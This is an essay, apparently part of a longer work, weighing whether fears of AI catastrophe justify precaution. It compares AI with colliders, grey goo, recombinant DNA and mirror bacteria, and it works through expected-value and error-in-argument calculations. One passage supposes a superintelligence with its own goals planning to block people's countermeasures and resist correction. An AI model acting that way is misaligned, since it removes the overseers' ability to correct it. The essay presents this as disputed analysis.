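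The agreement does not extend to nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning companies from releasing their models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such limits would concentrate power in a few companies and fail as soon as someone leaked a model. In their later essay, they write that other developers can match the most advanced systems within months. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. They also consider it a drawback if a policy restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

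But they don't always follow their own advice about robustness. They recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. That recommendation relies on their prediction that AI will be a normal technology. They also tell governments to be ready to change course if it isn't, which will only work if there is still time to do so.

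### Protections that work only if they come early

The AI Futures Project doubts there will be time. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to continue until it can do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider out of reach. It fears that humanity will get "exactly one chance" to handle the greatest danger. The group also gives everyday examples of measures that worked less well or cost more because people delayed them. Doctors could have slowed the spread of resistant bacteria by prescribing fewer antibiotics decades ago, and cities could have kept homes affordable by building more of them.

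The AI Futures Project's main example is Covid-19. On 3 March 2020, Cowen described two groups of people, those who extrapolated the growth in infections and those who expected the worst scenarios not to happen because they seldom do. He wrote that he didn't know which view was wiser, but that he was growing more concerned. The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who waited for certainty about the virus waited too long. It admits that critics could cite a false alarm instead, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It replies that it is only asking people to stop acting as if great uncertainty meant safety, not to believe every warning.

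A calculation shows how much depends on timing. In the example of the $20 trillion halt, suppose the 3% estimate comes from a 10% chance that the true risk is 30% and a 90% chance that it is zero, and that researchers will find out which is right within five years.

- If governments act now, the expected benefit is $30 trillion and the cost is $20 trillion, for a net gain of $10 trillion.
- If they wait, and halt development only if the danger turns out to be real, they have a 10% chance of gaining $300 trillion for $20 trillion. The expected net gain is $28 trillion.

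Even someone who thinks the halt is worth its cost today should therefore prefer to wait, if the halt would work as well in five years. But if AI had spread so widely by then that a halt would remove only a third as much of the risk, the expected gain from waiting would fall to $8 trillion, and acting now would be better. Waiting and acting now would be equally good if the halt kept 40% of its effect.

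If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a later halt could still have most of its effect, so there would be little reason to rush, but if AI starts improving itself as soon as the AI Futures Project expects, a halt in five years might achieve almost nothing. The calculation also assumes that the research will give a clear answer and that the catastrophe won't happen during the wait, and both assumptions favour waiting.

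## Would the same reasoning condemn every new technology?

A costly halt to AI makes sense only if AI is more dangerous than the many inventions that nobody proposes to halt. Critics who make the generality charge say that the usual argument gives no reason to think so. At its simplest, the argument they have in mind runs like this:

1. Technology T might cause human extinction.
2. Nobody should do anything that might cause human extinction.
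3. So nobody should develop T.

Suppose "might" in the first premise means only that nothing we know rules the outcome out. Let T be a new dishwasher. It might bankrupt a rival manufacturer, the lost jobs might help an extremist party into government, and that government might start a nuclear war. Nothing we know rules this out, so the argument implies that nobody should develop the dishwasher.

But abandoning the dishwasher might also lead to a nuclear war, if the company that had hoped to sell it went bankrupt. The second premise then forbids both developing the dishwasher and abandoning it, so people can't obey it, because they have to do one or the other. The same is true of AI. Lovre's argument only mentions that extinction is possible, so it is open to this objection unless he can say why that possibility deserves more attention than competing ones.

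### When the precaution might be the catastrophe

The philosopher Neil Manson made this objection to the precautionary principle in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that he found three parts in every version of it: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about what would cause it, and a remedy. In the version he called the catastrophe principle, the damage is catastrophic and the required knowledge is minimal, so people must apply the remedy if a catastrophe is possible for all anyone knows.

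Manson compared this to Pascal's wager. A well-known objection to the wager is that, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution, which would be a reason not to believe. Similarly, a precaution might itself be catastrophic. A halt to AI might move the work into secret military laboratories, or leave humanity without a vaccine that AI would have designed.

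Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to a strong version of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). This version requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Regulation also creates possible risks, so the principle forbids both regulating and not regulating.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the reply that Sunstein was attacking a straw man. Most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein himself proposed a version limited to catastrophes. The philosopher Daniel Steel has since turned Sunstein's objection into a requirement that no version of the principle recommend against the precaution it calls for. He advises people to decide what harm they want to prevent,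 then choose the lowest standard of evidence that meets this requirement.

If the mere possibility of disaster is enough to justify halting AI, it is also enough to rule out a halt, because a halt could drive research into secret laboratories. A standard that supports both conclusions is too low. People who want a halt need a higher standard that the dangers of halting don't meet, and they must then show that the danger from AI meets it.

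Nobody has found an obvious place to set that standard. Turner and Hartzell point out that if it is too low, every activity counts as a threat, and if it is too high, the precautionary principle is useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, defend the principle by adding a statement of how much scientific evidence it requires.

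*Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) proposes judging a possible catastrophe in two stages. People first ask whether there are good grounds for taking the danger seriously, however bad the catastrophe would be. If there are, they can accept weaker evidence the worse the catastrophe would be. Hopster's example of a danger that fails the first stage is the fear that 5G mobile networks will damage people's health. The harm would be enormous if the fear were correct, but the fear has no credible scientific basis, so the size of the harm doesn't affect the decision.

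Hopster admits that the boundary may be vague, though there are clear cases on either side. AI is a harder case than 5G because the AI researchers' median estimate of 10% would easily pass if it were reliable, but nobody can show that it is. Carter and Peterson object that it is far from obvious how to combine the probability of a harm with the quality of the evidence for that probability, but Hopster thinks people can do it.

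### Looking for the opposite story

Sven Ove Hansson, who used the dying lake to compare rules for cautious decisions, also developed tests for arguments of this kind. He calls them "mere possibility arguments" in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), a paper about nanotechnology. In the negative version, A can lead to B, and B would be bad, so people should not do A. In the positive version, people should do A because it can lead to B, and B would be good. Enthusiasts for nanotechnology predicted that it would eradicate major diseases and even revive frozen bodies. Hansson observes that enthusiasts and opponents each readily saw the uncertainty in the other side's predictions and played it down in their own.

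Hansson doesn't reject all arguments from mere possibility. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, points it at his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He has no reason to think it is, but he should still listen, since he loses nothing by putting the pistol down. Hansson contrasts this with a proposal to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a particular organ, because they might turn out to be toxic after years of use. That warning is much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments.

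One of Hansson's tests for a warning that A might lead to B is to look for an opposite effect of A that is at least as plausible and important as B. For example, insect-sized robots could be used as weapons, but they could also gather intelligence, which might make war less likely if countries knew more about what their rivals were doing. Terrorists might use the robots too, but the robots might also make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the question, but he values the test because it makes people examine their assumptions. If the opposite effect is only as plausible and important as B, the warning loses its force, but this doesn't show that A is a good idea.

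Hansson's other test is whether B is just as plausible without A. Some critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. He replies that any useful technology could do this, including whatever people would fund instead, so the fear is no reason to single out nanotechnology. For the same reason, he dismisses the fear that an action might start a war, unless something about that action makes war more likely.

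When applied to AI, the result of this test depends on who would stop. If everyone stops, superintelligence won't exist and so can't kill anyone. But the catastrophe may be about as plausible as before if only one company stops and an equally advanced, no more careful rival carries on. Extinction could therefore be a strong reason for an international agreement but a weak reason for a single company to stop. A company that uses this defence has to show that its own work isn't speeding up its rivals.

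### Many muggers

Hansson's tests apply when nobody can give probabilities. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) uses a related idea to protect people who calculate expected values from the mugger's argument. The paper continues Bostrom's dialogue, in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet for a tiny chance of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

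In their version, a stranger points to some other people in the alley. One of them might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the mugger. Absurd as this sounds, Pascal has no reason to think it less likely than the mugger's promise. The expected gain from refusing therefore cancels the expected gain from accepting, and Pascal keeps his wallet. The mugger had tricked him into considering only the remote possibilities that favored handing it over. The mugger's promise is also poor evidence that he would deliver, since someone with such powers would hardly need to ask for a wallet.

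Hiller and Hasan don't ignore a probability just because it is small. When Pascal drives, his exhaust has a slight chance of making the world worse and a smaller chance of making it better. These chances don't cancel, so he shouldn't take frivolous drives. He also steps away from the mugger, who is more likely to knock him out if he stays close.

The cancellation has to be almost exact, however. The mugger's promise was worth 100 days in expectation, so if the opposite promise is 1% less likely, it is worth 99. The difference of one day is what Pascal thinks his wallet is worth, and the mugger could make handing it over the better choice by raising his offer. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that Pascal should perhaps accept if the two sides are unequal, but says Pascal has no reason to think they are. When Yudkowsky first described the problem, he denied that rival possibilities could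 solve it this way.

Hiller and Hasan's reply works best when people know nothing that favours one side, as with Pascal in the alley. They believe it also gives reason to dismiss at least some of the remote threats to humanity in Balfour's story of the pint, though they don't say which. To use the reply against warnings about AI, someone has to show that AI is as likely to save humanity as to destroy it. Making up a story in which AI saves humanity doesn't show this, just as the mugger's made-up threat wasn't enough to support his case.

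### Inventions or successors?

One way to judge whether to fear AI more than other technologies is to look at how similar things have turned out, but the answer depends on what counts as similar. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander offers two reference classes. The first is major inventions since agriculture. There have been perhaps a hundred, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. The second is the roughly dozen occasions when an intelligent species gave rise to a more intelligent one, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*. He writes that the new species wiped out the old each time, which suggests a risk of about 100%.

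A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such records into estimates that never reach 0 or 100%. It adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases:

- For inventions, (0 + 1) / (100 + 2) is about 1%.
- For successor species, (12 + 1) / (12 + 2) is about 93%.

Someone who weights the successor species at 10% and the inventions at 90% gets an estimate of about 10%. That happens to match the AI researchers' median, but different weights would give a different estimate, and nobody can work out the right weights from the two records.

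Both classes are also weaker than they look. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so anyone counting would find no such invention, however dangerous inventions were. The successor species evolved from earlier ones over many generations, and a population that gradually turns into a new species has not been exterminated. Dogs, rats and crows all live alongside humans, who are far more intelligent, so a class of "species that share the planet with a cleverer one" would give a figure well below 93%. Richards and colleagues would add that AI needs people to supply its electricity and chips, whereas *Homo erectus* didn't depend on *Homo habilis* in that way.

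Alexander uses the 100% figure only to show that each side can answer one reference class with another, which some bloggers call "reference class tennis". He concludes that anyone who relies on a base rate has to argue for their choice of class, and complains that Cowen hasn't.

Experts can also choose the wrong comparison. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's weapons well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives. The relevant comparison was with nuclear chain reactions, which he could not have learned about from ordinary explosives. His mistake shows that a long record is useful only to the extent that the old cases resemble the new one, though it doesn't show that AI should be compared to successor species.

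### What makes AI different?

Defenders of the warnings can point to several differences between AI and a dishwasher. One is that they can describe, at least in outline, how AI would cause a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version of the principle that applies only if "a scientifically plausible mechanism exists" by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. The dishwasher doesn't meet this condition, because the story of how it would cause one is a string of coincidences. But engineered pathogens meet it more easily than AI does, since biologists know how diseases infect and kill people.

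People who warn that a superintelligence would kill everyone often don't explain how. The scientist Michael Nielsen, who used to work on AI, gives two reasons for this in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). If people can describe a method in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and anyone who did think of a good method would be wise not to publish it. Nielsen contrasts this with Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein's warning to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, since they could say which materials would undergo fission and why. If he is right, the missing details are only weak evidence against the danger. But they aren't evidence for it, and someone who fears some other unknown technology could make the same excuse.

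People can also check the evidence for each step in the argument separately, as Carlsmith did. Capable AI systems exist and are improving, which supports the early steps, while the steps about seeking power are more disputed. Nobody has built a machine that could turn the living world into copies of itself ("grey goo"), and there are serious doubts about whether anyone could, though Nielsen finds it plausible. The evidence for pathogens is stronger. Researchers accidentally made mousepox, a disease of mice, much more lethal, and Nielsen reports concern that someone could do the same to smallpox.

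The AI Impacts surveys found that many AI researchers are worried about their own field. Physicists don't have comparable worries about particle colliders, nor do radio engineers about 5G. This separates AI from those two technologies, but not from engineered pathogens, which also worry specialists. The researchers' worry also adds less to the case for AI risk than it seems to, because those who find Carlsmith's premises convincing are responding to the same arguments rather than supplying new ones.

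AI differs most from other technologies in that it might resist correction. A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but a superintelligence with its own goals could foresee that people would develop a countermeasure and act to prevent it. This would help explain why the old method of learning from accidents might fail. But critics dispute that AI systems will have such goals, so defenders can't use resistance as evidence that catastrophe is likely. The possibility of resistance mainly affects how bad things would be if the earlier steps in the argument came true.

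Nielsen is concerned less about resistance than about how much power a superintelligence would give to its user or to itself. Even a perfectly obedient one could do terrible damage if it took orders from a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to obtain weapons capable of killing nearly everyone. His argument broadens the danger from AI, but it also makes AI less unusual, because other technologies give people power too.

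Finally, nature provides a reassuring test for colliders but not for superintelligence. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years, some with far more energy than any collision physicists can produce. If such collisions could destroy the planet, they would probably have done so long ago. The natural record is less comforting for machines that copy themselves. Nielsen notes that something like grey goo has happened at least twice on Earth, at the origin of life and when oxygen built up in the atmosphere. The lack of a natural test for superintelligence removes one reason to dismiss the danger from AI, but it isn't a reason to expect that danger.

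The table gives a rough judgement of how five technologies do on these tests and on Hansson's search for an opposite story.

| Technology | Mechanism for extinction | Evidence for the steps | Widespread concern among specialists | Could resist correction | Reassuring natural test | Opposite story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | In outline | For some steps | Yes, but they disagree | Perhaps, by planning | No | Cures, and protection from other dangers |
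| Engineered pathogens | Yes | For many steps | Yes | By spreading and evolving | Only for natural diseases | Better vaccines |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | In outline | Very little | No | By copying themselves | No | New medical treatments |
| Particle colliders | Only in theory | Almost none | No | No | Yes | Scientific discoveries |
| 5G networks | None that is credible | None | No | No | Not needed | Better communication |

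Planned resistance is the only one of these features that separates AI from all the other technologies, and it is among the hardest to establish. But together the features put AI much closer to engineered pathogens than to 5G, which answers the charge that the case against AI would fit almost any technology. Defenders of that case must also take engineered pathogens just as seriously, but most people would accept that, and governments already restrict work on dangerous diseases. The charge still holds against anyone who warns about AI without giving evidence for the steps in their argument, because they offer only a story and an outline of a mechanism, which grey goo has too.

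Nielsen accepts much of the objection that this reasoning applies to technology in general. He thinks that if science continues under present institutions, people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. This worry extends to all of science and technology, and at times it has made him doubt whether he should work on either. But he doesn't conclude that all research should stop. He writes that humanity has coped surprisingly well with dangerous inventions so far, and that without superintelligence on the horizon he would probably leave the problem to future generations. He singles out AI because he expects it to speed up every other discovery, including the dangerous ones.

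His reasoning depends on the belief that such recipes can be found, which he admits rests partly on intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists believe this more readily than economists do because they have a better sense of what may be hidden in matter. An economist could reply that physicists tend to underestimate how hard it is to turn a discovery into something cheap.

### The cost of delay

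The opposite story about AI is also serious, because if AI brings the benefits Cowen expects, people will die because it came too late. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues that putting a heavy burden of proof on either side leads to extreme conclusions. He prefers to compare expected values, and thinks even this comparison justifies great caution about new technologies that could transform the world.

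About 60 million people die every year. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe superintelligence would prevent one in ten of those deaths. Each year of delay would then cost 6 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people alive today, so a year's delay would save as many lives as it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by

6 million / 8.3 billion = 0.07 percentage points.

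If a year's delay removed a tenth of the risk, it would save 25 million lives in expectation by the tournament experts' estimate of 3%, and about 3.2 million by the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. Someone who accepts the experts' estimate should favour the delay, while someone who accepts the superforecasters' should oppose it. If a superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, 30 million people it could have saved would die during the delay, and both should oppose it.

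These sums leave out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but comparatively little from a year's delay in AI. They also treat the benefits as certain, although a superintelligence that prevents millions of deaths is as speculative as one that causes them. If AI has only a 50% chance of preventing one death in ten, the expected deaths from a year's delay fall from 6 million to 3 million, and even someone who accepts 0.38% should narrowly prefer to wait.

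## How did earlier warnings of technological catastrophe turn out?

People who doubt the warnings about AI often point out that scientists have feared the end of the world before. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Others later feared that engineered microbes, self-copying machines, particle colliders or mirror-image bacteria would cause a catastrophe. None has happened. Whether that is reassuring about AI depends on how people estimated each danger, what they did about it, and whether anyone went ahead with the activity they thought was dangerous.

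### Setting fire to the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set off nuclear fusion throughout the atmosphere. The bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but its heat might also make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. That would release a lot of energy, which could make neighbouring nuclei fuse too and so spread the reaction. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's work in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that they needed more experiments to rule it out.

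Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did the first calculations and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". The best-known version of the argument is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. They didn't calculate a probability. They compared the energy that fusion would release in hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation:

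safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production.

The fire can spread only if this factor is below 1. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men assumed a deliberately high rate. The factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Its lowest value was about 1.6, according to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023). To ignite the air, fusion would have had to release 60% more energy than they had assumed, at a temperature of tens of billions of degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around a bomb reaches about one million degrees.

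Bethe also looked for evidence in stars, where the elements in air and water are common and temperatures at the centre reach about 20 million degrees. If those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up. He admitted that this argument had a weakness, because physicists knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory.

The 1946 report called for more work, and physicists did it. Gregory Breit's group repeated the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979, two scientists at Livermore calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains,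 and a 20-million-megaton bomb, compared with 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever exploded.

After talking to Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the project if calculation had shown the chance of destroying the Earth to be more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Three in a million was therefore the most he would accept, though many people have heard it as his estimate. The radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the estimated risk in 1975. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe told him in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations.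 None of these accounts includes a calculation that produces the number.

Bethe had earlier made a weaker claim. Time magazine reported that he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe later grew tired of the subject and played down how much concern there had been in 1945. The physicists exploded the first bomb before anyone had measured the fusion rates, so some of the best evidence that it was safe came after the decision to explode it.

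PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want AI developers to calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced system. The atomic bomb physicists could show that any nuclear reaction the bomb started in the air would die out, even under worst-case assumptions about nitrogen, but nobody has an equation that would let AI developers do the same.

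### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared they would create new infectious agents whose behaviour they couldn't predict. They feared epidemics and damage to the environment, not human extinction. According to *Trust in Science*, they worried most about experiments with genes for antibiotic resistance, bacterial toxins and DNA from viruses that cause cancer. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that many of the experimenters were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous organisms.

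Leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop the recombinant DNA experiments voluntarily until they could meet to assess the risks. They met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that every experiment should include measures to contain the organisms, matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. But nobody could estimate the risk well. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the participants planned to rely on intuition at first and revise their estimates as they learned more. The conference's report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), also advised against a few experiments altogether, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

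Not everyone thought that caution was worthwhile. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting that safety measures would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer. He said that scientists who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

The US National Institutes of Health modeled its rules on Asilomar's and began to relax them within a few years. Researchers have since done a vast number of recombinant DNA experiments, and no known epidemic has resulted. MIRI's *New report* (2015) notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists spotting a danger early and reducing it, and introduces a study by Katja Grace meant to check whether this is true.

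The outcome may have been good because the experiments were never very dangerous, or because the precautions prevented a disaster. Scientists later relaxed the rules and there was still no epidemic, so the first explanation is more likely for most of the work. But they could learn this safely only because they had started with strict rules and loosened them gradually. The precautions were also easy to reverse, since the original pause lasted less than a year.

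### Machines that copy themselves

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a microscopic machine, made of about a billion atoms, that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. The number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, which gives

2³⁶ = about 69 billion machines.

He wrote that such machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of raw materials first. He feared that they could escape and turn the living world into grey goo.

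Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear of grey goo to a wider public in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He argued that people should give up some research into nanotechnology, genetics and robotics. He gave no probability for grey goo, but for the overall risk of human extinction he cited the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30%.

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a reassessment. They argued that people could manufacture things with molecular precision in small factories bolted to a desk, which could not move around, feed on natural materials or evolve. They saw no need for a free-living machine that copies itself, which would be very difficult to build and bring little benefit. They still wanted governments to prohibit such machines, but considered new weapons a greater danger.

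Governments did little about grey goo because there was little to regulate. According to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, the US government was spending around $1.4 billion a year on nanotechnology in 2007, but none of it on Drexler's kind of machine, which existed only in calculations and computer models. Nordmann accused ethicists of nanotechnology of treating an improbable technology as if it were on its way.

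Nobody has built such a machine, so we don't know from experience whether it would be dangerous. The fear faded because Phoenix and Drexler described a safer way to get the same benefits. Fears about AI could fade in the same way if developers found they could get what they want without building systems that pursue their own goals.

### Particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York in 2000, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, people worried about three ways in which a collision might destroy the Earth:

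- Empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. A collision could tip it into a lower one, and the change would spread at the speed of light.
- A collision might create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks, that converted every nucleus it touched into more of the same.
- A collision might create a tiny black hole that grew until it swallowed the planet.

The main reassurance about the LHC comes from cosmic rays. According to a 2008 safety review by physicists working for CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, cosmic rays had already caused as many collisions like the LHC's on Earth as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. The comparison is imperfect because a particle created by a cosmic ray keeps moving at enormous speed and may pass straight through the Earth, whereas one created by two beams colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay.

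In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap for strangelets. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down, end up inside new stars and make those stars explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, so the physicists could calculate that the risk from RHIC was at most two in a billion per year.

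The physicist Adrian Kent objected in 2004 that such limits were nowhere near low enough. Over ten years, two in a billion per year becomes two in 100 million. With six billion people alive, the expected number of deaths could then be as high as

0.00000002 × 6 billion = 120.

Few people would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent argued that the limit on the probability of catastrophe would have to be about 10⁻¹⁵ per year to match how governments regulate radiation, even if nobody counted future generations. He also found mistakes in how different versions of the safety papers stated the probabilities. He did not claim that the RHIC collider was dangerous, and its safety report gave theoretical arguments as well as the astronomical limit.

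In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made in particle colliders would not endanger the Earth. Theory predicts that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would also have to shed its electric charge to be dangerous, because charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have lodged in the Earth long ago. And if stable, neutral black holes did exist, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument matters only if the ones before it fail. The colliders went ahead, and none of the feared disasters has happened.

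### When the calculation may be wrong

In a talk at Oxford, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A probability that small is correct only if there is no mistake in the physics or the arithmetic behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the consequence. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

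P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report contains only the first of these quantities, P(X given A). Suppose that figure is one in a billion, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second half of the formula is then one in a million. This makes the total risk about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

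The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Dar's argument about exploding stars has around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the argument was meant to establish.

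Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. Los Alamos was right about the atmosphere but badly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb it tested in 1954. The designers expected 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb produced 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

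But the formula doesn't show that the risk is high, because the answer depends on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed, and usually nobody knows that. The table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
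| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

A bad argument for safety isn't evidence of danger, because its conclusion may still be true, as happened with RHIC. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the safety argument had overlooked the fact that people could observe only a planet that had survived, which made the Earth's survival weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this by considering when planets like Earth formed, and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, even lower than Dar's limit.

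Ord and colleagues set a stricter test for the LHC's safety argument. If the experiment may cause at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They think nobody should assume it is that low without a substantial argument. A physicist could answer that nobody has given a reason to think it is higher, and that a flaw in the argument would not by itself create a black hole, make it stable and trap it in the Earth. Ord and colleagues allow for this reply, since they say that further independent arguments could reduce the risk considerably.

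Some critics object that, by this reasoning, people shouldn't even drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that the remote dangers of dropping it and of holding on to it cancel out, much as Hiller and Hasan reply to Pascal's mugger.

The formula matters much less for AI, because nobody has calculated that the risk is one in a billion. A small chance of error barely changes an estimate of 10%. It can pull a very high estimate down, however. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance that AI will kill everyone, but has a 20% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 10% if it were. The total is

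0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% = about 81%.

That is still alarming, but it is far from near certainty. So someone who is 99% sure of doom must be almost as sure that the argument contains no serious mistake.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Biologists can already make some mirror-image molecules, and some hoped to build a whole bacterium from them.

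In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect one whose molecules are all reversed. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could find enough food whose molecules have no handedness, it might spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species of plants and animals, including humans.

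The scientists gave no probability. They published a technical report of about 300 pages that examined each step. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody create one or fund attempts to unless new evidence showed it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Scientists still disagree about how much of the earlier research should stop too, such as work on mirror-image ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins.

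The warning about mirror bacteria has persuaded people to act before anyone could test it. The researchers who gave up a long-term goal had reason to look for flaws in the argument, so their agreement is more convincing than a warning from people with nothing to lose. But if everyone follows their advice, nobody will create a mirror bacterium or find out whether it would have been as dangerous as they feared. In fifty years, a sceptic could include it in a list of predicted disasters that never happened.

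### How many warnings were false alarms?

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner studied a longer list for the European Environment Agency in 2013. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, meaning that authorities had acted to prevent a harm and it later turned out that they didn't need to. They concluded that only four of the 88 were genuine:

- the swine flu that the US government feared in 1976, when it vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came
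- the artificial sweetener saccharin
- food irradiation
- southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

In the other cases, the danger was real, scientists hadn't yet settled the question, the authorities had never regulated the supposed danger, or the authorities had replaced one risk with another. So people who say the world is full of needless panics have often chosen poor examples.

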